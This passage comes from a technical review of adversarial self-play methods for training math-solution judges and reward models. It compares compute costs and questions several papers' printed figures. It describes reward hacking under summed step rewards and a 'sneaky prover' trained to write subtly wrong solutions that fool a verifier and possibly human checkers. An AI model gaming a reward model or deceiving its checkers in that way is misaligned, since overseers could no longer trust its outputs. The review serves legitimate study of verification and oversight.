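| Solver alone | 4.27 | 14.4 | 53.8 |
| Self-consistency | 3.33 | 16.7 | 70.0 |
| Math-Shepherd | 3.33 | 13.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 3.33 | 16.7 | 63.3 |
| SPC | 5.63 | 17.7 | 52.6 |
| Self-consistency + Math-Shepherd | 6.67 | 13.3 | 60.0 |
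| Self-consistency + Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 3.33 | 16.7 | 73.3 |
| Self-consistency + SPC | 6.67 | 23.3 | 73.3 |

Chen and colleagues highlight Qwen2.5-32B, which solved seven problems (23.3%) when voting was combined with SPC and five (16.7%) when it was combined with the human-labelled PRM. Even if voting with SPC solved the same five problems and two more, both extra problems would go in its favour a quarter of the time if the two methods were equally good. For each of the other two solvers, voting with SPC beat plain voting by one problem, and voting with a PRM did just as well.

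The critic alone did not help the distilled R1 model on AIME, where the score fell from 53.8% to 52.6%. Voting raised the score to 70.0%, so the model could often reach the right answer.

This is less surprising given that Critic-2 did much worse on the long solutions in DeltaBench, and the example above gives it a much smaller effect at those rates. A reasoning model also corrects its own false starts, so rejecting a wrong step may only save it a correction, while a false alarm may cut off a useful idea. AIME problems usually need longer solutions than MATH500 problems, which might explain why the same critic helped the same solver on MATH500. Chen and colleagues do not test this explanation, and a drop of a third of a problem would not need one by itself.

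### Was the computation equal?

Chen and colleagues used five solutions for every method with voting, "for a fair comparison". This makes the number of votes equal but not the computation, because for each solution found with SPC, the solver also writes steps that are discarded, and SPC critiques every attempt. Chen and colleagues report no token counts or running times for the search.

A rough estimate is possible, since the computation needed to write a token is roughly proportional to the size of the model. The cost of one guided solution, as a multiple of one ordinary solution, is then about

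t × (1 + (size of critic / size of solver) × (length of critique / length of step)),

where t is the number of attempts per accepted step. The released critic of Chen and colleagues has 7.6 billion parameters. Take t = 1.44 from the example and suppose that a critique is twice as long as a step. The estimates below leave out the cost of reading.

| Solver | One guided solution | Five guided solutions |
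|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.2 ordinary solutions | 21 ordinary solutions |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.1 ordinary solutions | 11 ordinary solutions |

On these assumptions, guiding Llama with the critic alone takes nearly as much compute as self-consistency with five solutions and gives about the same score. The critic is more useful with Qwen2.5-32B, where one guided solution takes about as much compute as two ordinary ones and matches a vote over five, because a small critic adds little compute to a large solver. A fair comparison for the critic combined with self-consistency would be a vote over about 21 solutions for Llama and 11 for Qwen, but Chen and colleagues report neither. Extra votes bring diminishing returns, so the combination might still score higher.

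The critic may also have to read a lot, because it needs the problem and all the earlier steps each time. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) reports token counts for a different system, which checks steps and either certifies an answer or declines to give one. Per problem, its verifier wrote about 44,800 tokens and read 71,600, while one ordinary solution took about 5,300 written tokens and 800 read. A vote with the same token budget would therefore use 8 solutions if only written tokens count, and 19 if reading counts as well. Over three runs, the verifier was right on 92 of the 105 answers it certified, or 87.6%. Self-consistency that answered only when all eight solutions agreed was right on 29 of 35, or 82.9%. This slightly favours checking steps, but the comparison rests on few answers and uses the smaller budget, which ignores reading.

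Someone with a fixed budget could also choose a better solver. Llama with the critic and five votes solved 62.8% of MATH500, using two models of about eight billion parameters each. The distilled R1 model, which is about the size of one of them, solved 87.7% alone, although its solutions are much longer. Chen and colleagues also don't report how many problems Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they trained into the critic, solves alone. If it solves more than Llama, it may be more useful as the solver than as Llama's critic.

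### Step-guided search in other work

Other researchers have more carefully compared step-guided search with simpler methods, with mixed results. They mostly used PRMs rather than critics that write their reasons.

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested a seven-billion-parameter mathematical solver and a PRM of the same size on 23 sets of problems. In the method closest to SPC's, the solver writes six candidates for each step, and the search keeps the one the PRM scores highest. Beam search is similar but keeps several partial solutions at once, four in these tests.

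| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote over 8 solutions | 71.4 |
| Best of 8 finished solutions, by the PRM's last score | 72.7 |
| Best of 6 candidates at each step | 71.6 |
| Best of 20 candidates at each step | 71.2 |
| Beam search with 4 partial solutions | 71.9 |
| At least one of 8 solutions right | 79.8 |

None of the searches did better than choosing among eight finished solutions, even though they generated considerably more tokens. Choosing the best candidate at each step did about as well as a majority vote. Chen and colleagues found the same for their critic alone. Raising the number of candidates from 6 to 20 didn't help. Often one of the solver's eight solutions was right but the PRM didn't pick it, so the PRM limited the results more than the number of attempts did.

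Cinquin and colleagues blame the PRM's scoring of early steps. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Even a perfect judge of steps would have a somewhat lower correlation at early steps, because a solution with a correct third step can still go wrong at the ninth. The lower correlation is a problem for a search that uses scores to predict success, but it is weaker evidence against a critic that only has to reject false statements.

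How much guidance helps also depends on the number of solutions sampled. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that guided search on GSM8K and MATH beat repeated sampling with few samples, but improved more slowly as the number of samples grew and eventually fell behind. Chen and colleagues tested only five votes, which may be within the range where guidance looks best.

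*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. A search that keeps only the top-scored path fails when a hopeless path scores higher than every promising one. A noisy judge is most dangerous with a weak solver, because a weak solver produces more hopeless paths that the judge might score too high. If the search keeps several paths, it fails only when several such errors happen together, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. SPC's search keeps one path, but its five separate runs give some of the same protection.

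The MATH500 results fit this pattern when measured by the share of failures removed instead of points gained. The critic removed 14% of Llama's failures, 23% of Qwen's and 37% of the distilled R1 model's. But self-consistency followed the same pattern, removing 16%, 18% and 37%, so the simpler explanation may be that a weak solver's failures are harder to fix by any method.

The most favourable recent result comes from Fadeeva and colleagues, whose search is also the closest to SPC's. They run it several times and take a majority vote, and report higher average accuracy than voting and beam search while the solver writes fewer tokens. The search accepts steps at random in proportion to their scores, which keeps the solutions more varied, as voting requires. However, the token count leaves out the two judges, which write no critiques but have seven billion parameters each, compared with 1.5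 billion for the main solver.

Large judges face the same objection as SPC's critic for Llama, that the judge might as well solve the problem itself. *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026) replaces the trained judge with an ordinary large model, which guides a small solver by favoring text to which it assigns a higher probability than the solver does. With equal budgets for guidance, this matched or beat search guided by a 72-billion-parameter PRM on most benchmarks. Its average accuracy was within 0.4 points of the large model's accuracy when it solved the problems itself, so any advantage over using the large model alone has to come from using less compute.

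Other ways of using a judge need less compute. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) proposes that a program check each candidate step first, so that the PRM scores only the steps that pass. If the program rejected 20% of candidates, the PRM would have 20% fewer steps to score, though this saving is calculated, not measured. The method would suit errors like the extra digit in 11121, which a program can find with almost no compute. *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025) judges whole solutions instead of steps. Its verifier first scores two solutions, and the solver generates more only if both look wrong. With up to a few solutions per problem, this was more accurate than self-consistency, and with more it was about as accurate, using between one and three times fewer tokens. On AIME 2025, with a 32-billion-parameter solver, it reached 77% using three quarters of the tokens that self-consistency used. Most of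 that saving comes from stopping early on easy problems, which SPC's search cannot do because it critiques every step, however easy the problem is.

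## What changes when the critic is a scoring model trained against a live opponent?

SPC's critic learned from batches of games collected in advance, and the critic playing in those games never changed. In APRM the generator and the judge both keep learning while they play, so each faces a recent version of the other. The judge is a PRM instead of a critic, so it takes less compute to run in a search and is easier to use as a reward for training a solver.

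### The players and their turns

Juneja and colleagues build both players from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The generator rewrites a step of a reference solution from the MATH dataset, fixed rules determine whether the rewrite is wrong, and the PRM scores it. Because the correct steps come from the reference solutions, the method doesn't need the PRM800K labels that SPC used to prepare both of its players.

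The generator and the PRM take turns training, each for five updates while the other stays frozen. Half of the solution steps the PRM trains on are reference steps, and the other half are errors from the current generator and earlier versions of it. The older errors keep the PRM from forgetting how to detect crude mistakes while it learns to detect subtle ones.

Both players train with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far one batch of results can move a model. Juneja and colleagues combine it with optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA). Two models that each react to the other's last move can circle without settling, and OGDA damps this by counting the current gradient twice and subtracting the previous one:

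zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − η · (2F(zₜ) − F(zₜ₋₁)).

Here z stands for the parameters of both models, F for the gradients of their losses and η for the learning rate. A full run of 5,000 time steps took 72 GPU hours, 20% more than the 60 for ReST-MCTS, the strongest trained baseline in the comparison.

### What the middle payoff teaches

The generator receives +1 if the PRM accepts its error, 0 if the PRM catches it and −1 if the rewrite contains no error. The PRM receives +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. Chen and colleagues instead penalise a caught error as heavily as a rewrite with no error.

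With a again for the attack success rate and w for the win rate, the APRM generator's average reward is

a × w − (1 − a) = a × (1 + w) − 1,

compared with 2 × a × w − 1 in SPC. If the judge catches everything, w is 0 and SPC's generator earns −1 whatever it writes. APRM's generator earns a − 1, which still rises as more of its rewrites are wrong. The middle payoff therefore teaches the generator to make real errors before it can hide them.

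The drawback is that it also encourages caution. A generator that can always produce an obvious error is guaranteed a reward of 0, so a subtler attempt is worth making only if a × (1 + w) is greater than 1. If the PRM would accept half of the subtle errors (w = 0.5), more than two thirds of the attempts must actually be wrong (a > 2/3). In SPC, an obvious error is a certain loss, so any attempt with a chance of winning is better.

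The die example fits this account, with a crude miscount after 500 time steps and the misleading average after 3,000. But Juneja and colleagues selected those outputs and don't report the generator's success rate over time, so it is hard to tell whether the PRM faced harder errors throughout training or only occasionally.

### Do the scores express degrees of confidence?

A PRM usually learns to match its probabilities to labels. If 60% of the steps that look a certain way are correct, its best score for them is 0.6. APRM rewards the verdict instead. Suppose the PRM answers "correct" with probability q on steps that are correct with probability p. Its average reward is

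(2p − 1) × (2q − 1).

For p = 0.6 this is 0.2 × (2q − 1), which is highest when q = 1, so the game rewards certainty even when the evidence is weak.

A KL penalty, as in SPC, and an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading probability over several outputs, both counteract this, but each has a weight of only 0.01. With those weights and a starting model that is undecided between the two verdicts, the best q for p = 0.6 is still above 99.999%. Training may stop well before q gets that high, but the rewards don't make 0.6 the best score.

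This does little harm if the PRM only has to accept or reject a step. It matters more when a search uses the PRM's scores to rank solutions or a solver trains on those scores. Juneja and colleagues report that APRM leads in accuracy, precision, recall and F1 on a subset of PRM800K's test steps. All four metrics measure accept-or-reject verdicts, so they don't measure whether nine in ten steps scored 0.9 are correct.

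### Rules instead of completions

The first four tests check that the rewrite is close but not identical to the reference step. The other tests apply only to rewrites that pass all four.

| Test | Condition |
|---|---|
| Length | between half and twice that of the reference step |
| Similarity of meaning | between 0.5 and 0.9, according to a small language model |
| Copying | the rewrite is not identical to the reference |
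| Edit distance | at most 35% of the text |
| Symbolic comparison | the two expressions do not simplify to the same thing |
| Numerical comparison | their values differ by more than 0.000001 somewhere |
| Algebra | the rewrite contains an illegal operation, such as division by zero |
| Theorems | a theorem's conditions do not hold |
| Units | the units are inconsistent |
| Numbers, names and operators | between 50% and 95% overlap with the reference |
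| Variables | a symbol has changed its role |

These checks are fast and return the same result every time. They can also label errors that leave the final answer intact, which SPC's completion check discards. Juneja and colleagues give an example that their trained PRM caught and ReST-MCTS missed. A solver evaluates (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1 by cancelling x − 1 and gets 5. The cancellation divides by zero, and the expression has no value at x = 1, although its limit there is 5.

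How the tests combine is less clear. As printed, the formula seems to require every test after the first four to signal an error. A simple miscount would then not qualify, because it violates no theorem and has no unit error. The program presumably accepts fewer signals, but which ones it accepts matters a great deal. The symbolic and numerical tests also give no result when they can't turn a step into an expression, and many steps are mostly words.

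A larger weakness is that a step can differ from the reference and still be correct, but the comparison detects only the difference. Suppose the reference step ends with 2x + 6 = 10 and the rewrite with x + 3 = 5. Both equations give x = 2. If the program compares them by moving everything to one side, it gets 2x − 4 and x − 2, which differ symbolically and numerically. If the rewrite then counts as an error, the game penalises the PRM for rightly accepting it. SPC's game can likewise penalise its critic for rightly accepting true but useless steps.

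The closeness tests make this less likely, because a small change to a correct calculation usually makes it wrong. But some printed examples look too different from the original to pass these tests. The only correct step shown for the die problem has 213 characters, and the rewrite from time step 3,000 has 382. Turning one into the other takes at least 169 insertions, or 44% of the longer text, which is over the 35% limit. The rewrite from time step 1,000 shares hardly any wording with the correct step. These two may be rewrites of other steps that the example leaves out, or the filters may have worked differently in practice.

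The limits also allow only a narrow range of errors. Two texts that differ by a few characters usually score high on similarity of meaning, often above 0.9. The upper limit on similarity could therefore exclude one-digit slips, including the early miscount in the die example, while the limit on edits excludes errors that need a rewritten argument. Juneja and colleagues chose the thresholds by validation and report that nearby values give similar results. That supports the choice of thresholds but doesn't measure how often the labels are right.

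### Solver accuracy and the printed averages

ReST-MCTS trains a PRM on labels from a tree search, which explores many partial solutions and scores steps by how well they lead to the right answer. Juneja and colleagues compared ReST-MCTS with APRM, using two open models from OpenAI (GPT-OSS) and two from Google (Gemma) as solvers. They state that all methods used equivalent computation at test time, which SPC's search experiments did not control for.

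The problems came from MATH500, JEEBench (the entrance examination for the Indian Institutes of Technology), OlympiadBench, AIME 2025 and the AMC, an American school competition easier than the AIME. The table gives APRM's gain over ReST-MCTS in percentage points, calculated from the printed scores.

| Solver | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | AIME25 | AMC | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
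| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.2 | +1.2 | +5.1 | +3.5 | +3.3 | +2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | +4.7 | +5.7 | +2.3 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −1.8 | +4.1 | +6.4 | +1.3 | −0.4 | +1.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −1.4 | +2.4 | +3.7 | +3.1 | +1.4 | +1.8 |
| Mean | −0.9 | +3.1 | +5.2 | +2.6 | +1.6 | +2.3 |

APRM does best on OlympiadBench and has no advantage on MATH500, whose problems are the most like APRM's training data. This gives some support to the claim that it handles unfamiliar problems better.

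The average gain is +2.3 points, however, and Juneja and colleagues claim +3.4. Their printed averages don't match the scores beside them.

| Solver | ReST-MCTS, printed average | ReST-MCTS, plain mean | APRM, printed average | APRM, plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81.7 | 80.7 | 83.0 | 83.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 82.3 | 80.3 | 85.0 | 83.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 72.6 | 79.9 | 85.2 | 81.8 |
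| Gemma-3-12B | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.6 | 52.9 |

Weighting the test sets by size can't explain this. For Gemma-3-27B the printed averages differ by 12.6 points, but the largest gap on any single set is 6.4. The printed averages don't produce +3.4 either, since their four differences average +4.6.

A second headline figure, +5.3 points on JEEBench, also doesn't match the printed scores, which give +3.1 there and +5.2 on OlympiadBench. A draft sentence in the paper's appendix names OlympiadBench as the set with the largest gain, so the headline figure may be attributed to the wrong benchmark.

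The headings for AIME25 and AMC are probably also swapped. AIME 2025 has 30 problems and the AMC set has 83. Three of the methods prompt a model without a trained PRM. All twelve of their scores under "AIME25" correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 83 (for example, 85.5% is 71 problems), and all twelve under "AMC" correspond to whole numbers out of 30. If the headings are swapped, the averages stay the same, but the gain on AIME, the harder test, is 1.6 points instead of 2.6.

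The averages also affect Juneja and colleagues' claim that, with Gemma-3-27B, ReST-MCTS falls 7.6 points behind the best prompting methods, while APRM's advantage grows with the size of the solver. The 7.6 is the gap to Tree of Thoughts, in which a model proposes several next steps and rates them itself. ReST-MCTS's plain mean is 2.2 points higher than that of Tree of Thoughts. The prompting method with the highest mean for Gemma-3-27B is a language model used as a judge, at 80.7, and APRM beats it by only 1.1 points. Across the four solvers, APRM's gain over the best prompting method is about 2.5 points, compared with the claimed 4.2.

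Results outside mathematics are mixed. On SciBench, a set of university science problems, APRM with GPT-OSS-120B scored 64.0%, above ReST-MCTS (62.3%) and Tree of Thoughts (61.4%). With Gemma-3-12B it scored 43.2%, above ReST-MCTS (41.8%) but below Tree of Thoughts (47.6%). Juneja and colleagues also describe a chemistry solution in which the PRM detected a missing conversion from centimetres to metres, but the example is doubtful because the pressures printed with that solution already include the conversion.

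Juneja and colleagues have since presented the work as a poster at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. In their conference summary, they repeat that the largest gains came on problem types outside the training data, but they give no corrected figures. Their project page still lists +3.4 and +5.3.

### Using the scores to train a solver

The largest reported gains come from using APRM as a reward. Juneja and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B on MATH problems with GRPO. In this method, the solver writes a group of solutions to each problem (here 16) and learns from how each solution's reward compares with the group's average. One version received a reward only for a correct final answer, and the others also received a PRM's scores.

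| Reward | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | AIME25 | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.8 | 43.2 | 35.6 | 53.0 | 23.3 |
| Final answer only | 80.0 | 48.2 | 40.0 | 59.8 | 21.0 |
| With ReST-MCTS | 83.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 | 61.4 | 23.3 |
| With APRM | 86.8 | 58.6 | 48.0 | 65.7 | 25.3 |

On MATH500, APRM beats the answer-only reward by 6.8 points, which is nearly three standard errors even if the two scores are treated as independent. It beats ReST-MCTS by 3.8 points, which is less than two standard errors, though it also leads on the other four test sets. The table gives only one figure per method, so it doesn't show the variation between runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning.

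The first row is labeled as ordinary step-by-step solutions, but its scores are identical to those for self-consistency in the earlier comparison. If those scores came from a vote and the rest from single solutions, the table understates the gain from training. This wouldn't affect the comparison between rewards.

How the scores enter the reward is a bigger concern. Juneja and colleagues add up the PRM's probabilities over all the steps, which favors longer solutions. A wrong solution with ten steps scored 0.9 each gets 9 points. A correct one with five steps scored 0.98 each gets 4.9, or 5.9 with an extra point for the right answer. If the game has also pushed the PRM's probabilities towards 0 or 1, the sum is close to the number of steps it accepts.

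*Stop Summation* identifies summed step rewards as the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs, in which the solver learns to write whatever steps score highly. It proposes using the lowest future step reward instead, so that extra steps can't make up for a bad one. Gemma's higher scores on all five test sets suggest that hacking did not ruin its training. Juneja and colleagues do not report whether Gemma's solutions became longer, which would be the first sign of hacking.

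### What does the live opponent add?

Juneja and colleagues tested APRM without the entropy bonus and without OGDA, using GPT-OSS-20B as the solver.

| Version | MATH | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full APRM | 91.0 | 73.0 | 90.0 |
| No entropy bonus | 86.4 | 69.4 | 85.5 |
| No OGDA | 84.6 | 67.9 | 83.7 |
| Neither | 83.6 | 67.2 | 82.8 |

If these results are taken at face value, APRM's success depends on keeping the game stable. The full version of APRM averages 84.7, compared with 81.3 for ReST-MCTS on the same three sets. APRM's average falls to 80.4 without the entropy bonus and 78.7 without OGDA, so removing either one would put it behind ReST-MCTS.

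The ablation scores are strangely regular, though. On every test set, the three reduced versions score 95%, 93% and 92% of the full version's score, to within about a tenth of a point. Separately measured scores rarely fall in such even proportions. The SciBench results with Gemma-3-12B are similarly regular, with APRM scoring 3% to 4% higher than ReST-MCTS on all ten parts. Juneja and colleagues don't comment on either pattern, and the ablation deserves little weight until somebody repeats it.

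None of these versions freezes the generator, so APRM, like SPC, lacks a control in which the judge is trained on errors from a fixed generator. ReST-MCTS can't serve as that control because it also gets its steps and labels differently.

Juneja and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B with the larger Llama-2-13B as the generator, the PRM, or both. Replacing both raised solver accuracy by about 3.8 points, and changing the generator helped more than changing the PRM. They suggest that a larger generator exposes the PRM to a wider range of errors. But Llama-2-13B is older and much weaker at mathematics than Llama-3.1-8B, so greater skill at devising errors probably does not explain the gain. Its mistakes may instead be different, which would be indirect evidence that the source of the errors matters but would not show that the errors must become harder.

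The entropy bonus and the KL penalty are meant to stop the generator from repeating the same few errors. Juneja and colleagues prove that under a KL penalty the best strategy gives every possible output some probability. This rules out a complete collapse but doesn't guarantee useful variety, because the probability can be extremely small. For example, if two outputs start out equally likely and the entropy and KL weights are both 0.01, an output with an expected reward 0.1 lower than the other's ends up about 150 times rarer. If the gap is 0.5, it ends up about 70 billion times rarer.

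Juneja and colleagues also argue that the regularised game has a unique Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, and that OGDA approaches it at an exponential rate. The penalties make each player's objective strongly concave, meaning that with the opponent fixed, it curves down towards a single best strategy. They conclude that the joint game is strongly monotone, as the convergence proof requires, but this doesn't follow. Suppose one player chooses x to maximise xy − τx²/2 and the other chooses y to maximise xy − τy²/2. Both objectives are strongly concave for any positive τ, but each player's best reply is 1/τ times the other's number, so with τ = 0.02 a small move away from zero leads to a best reply 50 times as large. For strong monotonicity, the interaction between the players must either cancel, as it would if the second player's gain were −xy,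 or be weak relative to the penalties. APRM's payoffs are not exact opposites, and its penalties have weights of 0.01 compared with rewards of up to 1, so strong monotonicity needs its own proof. The theory also concerns probabilities over a finite set of outputs, while training changes the weights of neural networks, where even the concavity may fail. Juneja and colleagues say that they do not claim to find the equilibrium, so the theorem is best read as a motivation for OGDA.

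### The errors that APRM misses

APRM repeatedly accepted steps that use a theorem without checking its conditions. In one example, it accepted GPT-OSS-120B's use of the Alternating Series Test to decide whether the series with terms (−1)^⌊√n⌋/√n converges, where ⌊√n⌋ is the square root of n rounded down. The test requires the sign to change with every term, but here the signs come in runs of three minuses, five pluses, seven minuses and so on.

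The comment printed with this example mistakenly describes the series as conditionally convergent, when it diverges. The first three runs have sums of about −2.28, +2.09 and −2.04, and the sums of later runs approach 2 in size, so the running total never converges. People evidently find such errors hard to check too.

In the other example, the solver had to decide whether a/(1 + a²) + b/(1 + b²) + c/(1 + c²) is at most 3/2 for positive numbers a, b and c that add up to 3. It used Jensen's inequality, which requires the function x/(1 + x²) to be concave over the whole range. The function is concave only up to √3, and one of the numbers can be larger. The conclusion is still true, because x/(1 + x²) never exceeds 1/2, so a check of the final answer would miss this error too.

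Juneja and colleagues report that the generator struggles to produce errors of this kind and suggest that its size may be the cause. There are two other possible causes, which a larger generator would not fix. The first is the rule-based check. It includes a test for a theorem's conditions, but a program can't easily determine from a written step which theorem is in use and whether it applies. If the check doesn't flag a misused theorem as an error, the generator gets −1 for writing one and learns to avoid it. The second is the limit on edits, which may rule out such rewrites because replacing a valid argument with a misapplied theorem usually changes most of the step.

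These gaps cause problems in a search. *OC-PRM* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues) analyses the case where a PRM picks the best of many solutions. False alarms mainly increase the number of samples needed, whereas wrongly accepted steps limit the accuracy the PRM can reach. If 5% of its top-ranked solutions rest on a misused theorem, sampling more solutions won't raise the accuracy of its picks above 95%.

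## What if the opponent writes whole solutions, or must repair the damage instead of judging it?

SPC and APRM both need an automatic check that a rewritten step is wrong, and both checks sometimes count a correct step as an error. Four related games don't need such a check because they rely mainly on the answer key, which is more dependable. But three of the four mainly train a better solver instead of a judge.

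### Whole solutions written to deceive

The oldest of the four came from OpenAI in July 2024, nine months before SPC. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to write full solutions to grade-school problems, and a small model, the verifier, to score them. A prompt tells the prover to be either helpful or sneaky. Both roles aim for a high score from the verifier, but the helpful prover should give a right answer and the sneaky prover a wrong one. A program compares each answer with the key, so nobody has to locate the error. Both models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute.

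Each round trains a new verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong. Training raises the average of

log σ(V(right) − V(wrong)),

where V is the verifier's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the difference into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 for the right solution gives 88%. The pairs come from the starting prover and from the provers of all earlier rounds, much as APRM's PRM keeps training on old errors.

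The prover's reward is based on the verifier's scores for a batch of solutions, shifted to average 0. A solution that scores below average gets a reward of −1, whatever its answer. One that scores above average gets its shifted score if its answer suits the prover's role, and the negative of that score if it doesn't. For example, a sneaky solution with a shifted score of 1.5 gets 1.5 if its answer is wrong and −1.5 if it is right.

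The sneaky prover's errors became subtler. Late in round 0, it answered a question about three exams with three false calculations, one of which was 45 + 90 = 110. By round 3, its solution to a problem about painting 1,150 square feet, at 400 square feet per gallon, went wrong at only one division. It gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounded up to four gallons instead of three and charged each of two flatmates $100 instead of $75. GPT-4's ratings of short passages show the same trend, with the average passage improving while the worst one stayed bad. The prover's errors were thus becoming more like those that SPC plants directly.

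The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against the verifier from each round, using three different rewards. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, none of the attacks on verifiers from after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, two of the three attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust. The researchers suspect that a sneaky prover can predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself, though they can't rule out poor training settings. SPC could have the same problem, because its generator and critic start from the same seven-billion-parameter model. That would be consistent with SPC's small second-round gain, but the two set-ups differ in too many ways to be sure.

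Another of their experiments is relevant to both step games. They tried a reward that gave a prover the verifier's score when its answer suited its role and a fixed −2 otherwise, which made being wrong more important than being convincing. Training went worse, and a tiny classifier could still tell the two provers' solutions apart late in training. Since one prover is mostly right and the other mostly wrong, a verifier can then score well by recognising which prover wrote a solution. The same shortcut exists in SPC, where solvers write the correct steps and the generator writes the wrong ones, and in APRM, where the correct steps come from reference solutions. SPC's gains on human-labelled errors show that its critic learned more than this, but a small classifier would be a simple way to measure how easy the shortcut is.

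### Could people follow the solutions?

Kirchner and colleagues cared most about legibility, or how easily a reader can check a solution. They gave 75 people 45 seconds to judge each solution and collected nearly 16,000 judgements. Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the starting model's and reached the right answer much more often.

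A prover trained only for right answers solved more problems than the helpful prover, but its solutions became hard to follow. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI pits AI models against each other*, people made nearly twice as many errors when they judged those solutions. Kirchner and colleagues call the helpful prover's loss of accuracy a "legibility tax".

They also report that people became worse at catching the sneaky prover's errors, which would mean that fooling a small model carries over to fooling a person. That evidence is much weaker because it comes from a pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could explain the decline.

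*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes a way to avoid the tax. One model first learns to solve problems as accurately as possible, and a second learns to rewrite the first model's solutions so that a verifier can check them. The paper reports no loss of accuracy but leaves tests with human readers to future work.

### An honest solver as the opponent

In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, published in December 2025, no model plants errors. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, have a solver try to answer each problem correctly while a second model, the discriminator, accepts or rejects its reasoning in pieces of roughly 320 tokens. The solver's reward is

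(1 for a right final answer, otherwise 0) + (share of pieces accepted).

A solver can't raise the share just by writing more, so this reward avoids the bias towards long solutions in APRM's summed scores.

The discriminator earns one reward for telling the solver's pieces from pieces of reference solutions, and another, with half the weight, for verdicts that match whether the final answer is correct. Neither reward measures whether a piece is correct. The first favours rejecting a correct piece if its style shows that it came from the solver. If one bad piece out of ten makes the final answer wrong, the second favours rejecting all ten.

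A side experiment shows how much the first reward can change a solver's style. Liu and colleagues trained a discriminator to tell Gemini's reasoning from DeepSeek's, then used it to train a solver. Human experts could tell the solver's reasoning from Gemini's 82.3% of the time before this training and 55.9% afterwards, which is close to guessing. The discriminator's ability to spot errors probably comes more from its initial training, in which it learned to imitate verdicts by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model.

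The main results are for the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model, which SPC's search experiments also used as a solver. Its discriminator has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Final answer only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| Final answer and an ordinary small model as critic | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| Final answer and the prepared discriminator, frozen | 58.6 | 42.0 |
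| Final answer and the discriminator, still learning | 61.3 | 44.3 |

The headline gain of 7.3 points on AIME 2024 is relative to no extra training. The gain over ordinary reinforcement learning is 5.0 points. Letting the discriminator keep learning accounts for 2.7 of those points, which is less than one of the test's 30 problems. Liu and colleagues averaged three training runs for their main results but don't report how much the runs differed. A distilled Llama model with eight billion parameters gained 10.0 points on AIME 2024, again relative to no extra training. The seven-billion-parameter model gained only 0.5 points on MATH500, where it already scored 94.3%.

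All seven benchmarks measure the solver, which works alone after training. Whether the discriminator could find errors in another model's solutions remains unknown.

### Carrying on from a damaged solution

GASP, introduced in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026), trains a model to recover from an error instead of reporting it. One model plays two roles. As the polluter, it edits one passage of a correct solution, about a tenth of the reasoning. As the agent, it receives the problem and the solution through the end of the edited passage, and must continue to the final answer. The agent earns 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, and the polluter earns 1 when the agent fails.

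In GASP, an agent given the base-4 solution ending in 11121 would have to notice the extra digit and still answer 1121. SPC uses such continuations to decide whether a step is wrong, while GASP trains the agent on them. GASP also rewards its polluter for a true but useless passage that makes the agent fail. This reward does less harm than in SPC, because the agent never learns to call the passage wrong.

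GASP trains only on MATH problems that the model solved in all four attempts before training, so a failure probably comes from the damage. At first, however, the agent almost never recovers. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so it provides no training signal when they all fail. With GASP's 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 47% if each attempt has a 1% chance, but only 6% if each has a 0.1% chance.

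Li and colleagues therefore give the model both the original and the edited passage, ask it for a short repair, and train it to produce that repair from the edited passage alone. They argue that imitating a repair helps roughly in proportion to the probability the model already assigns to it, so the model should learn faster from its own repairs than from GPT-5's. This argument depends on the gradients being similar in size, which is doubtful because unlikely text usually produces larger ones, but the results are consistent with its conclusion.

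The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, one of four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the first test, GPT-5 plants an error in a solution to a GSM8K problem, and the model must still reach the right answer. In MR-GSM8K, the model must instead judge a finished solution, find its first wrong step and explain the mistake.

| Version | Right answer after a planted error | First error found and explained |
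|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| Without repairs to imitate | 28.5 | 19.2 |
| With the polluter frozen | 33.2 | 22.4 |
| With repairs written by GPT-5 | 38.5 | 25.9 |
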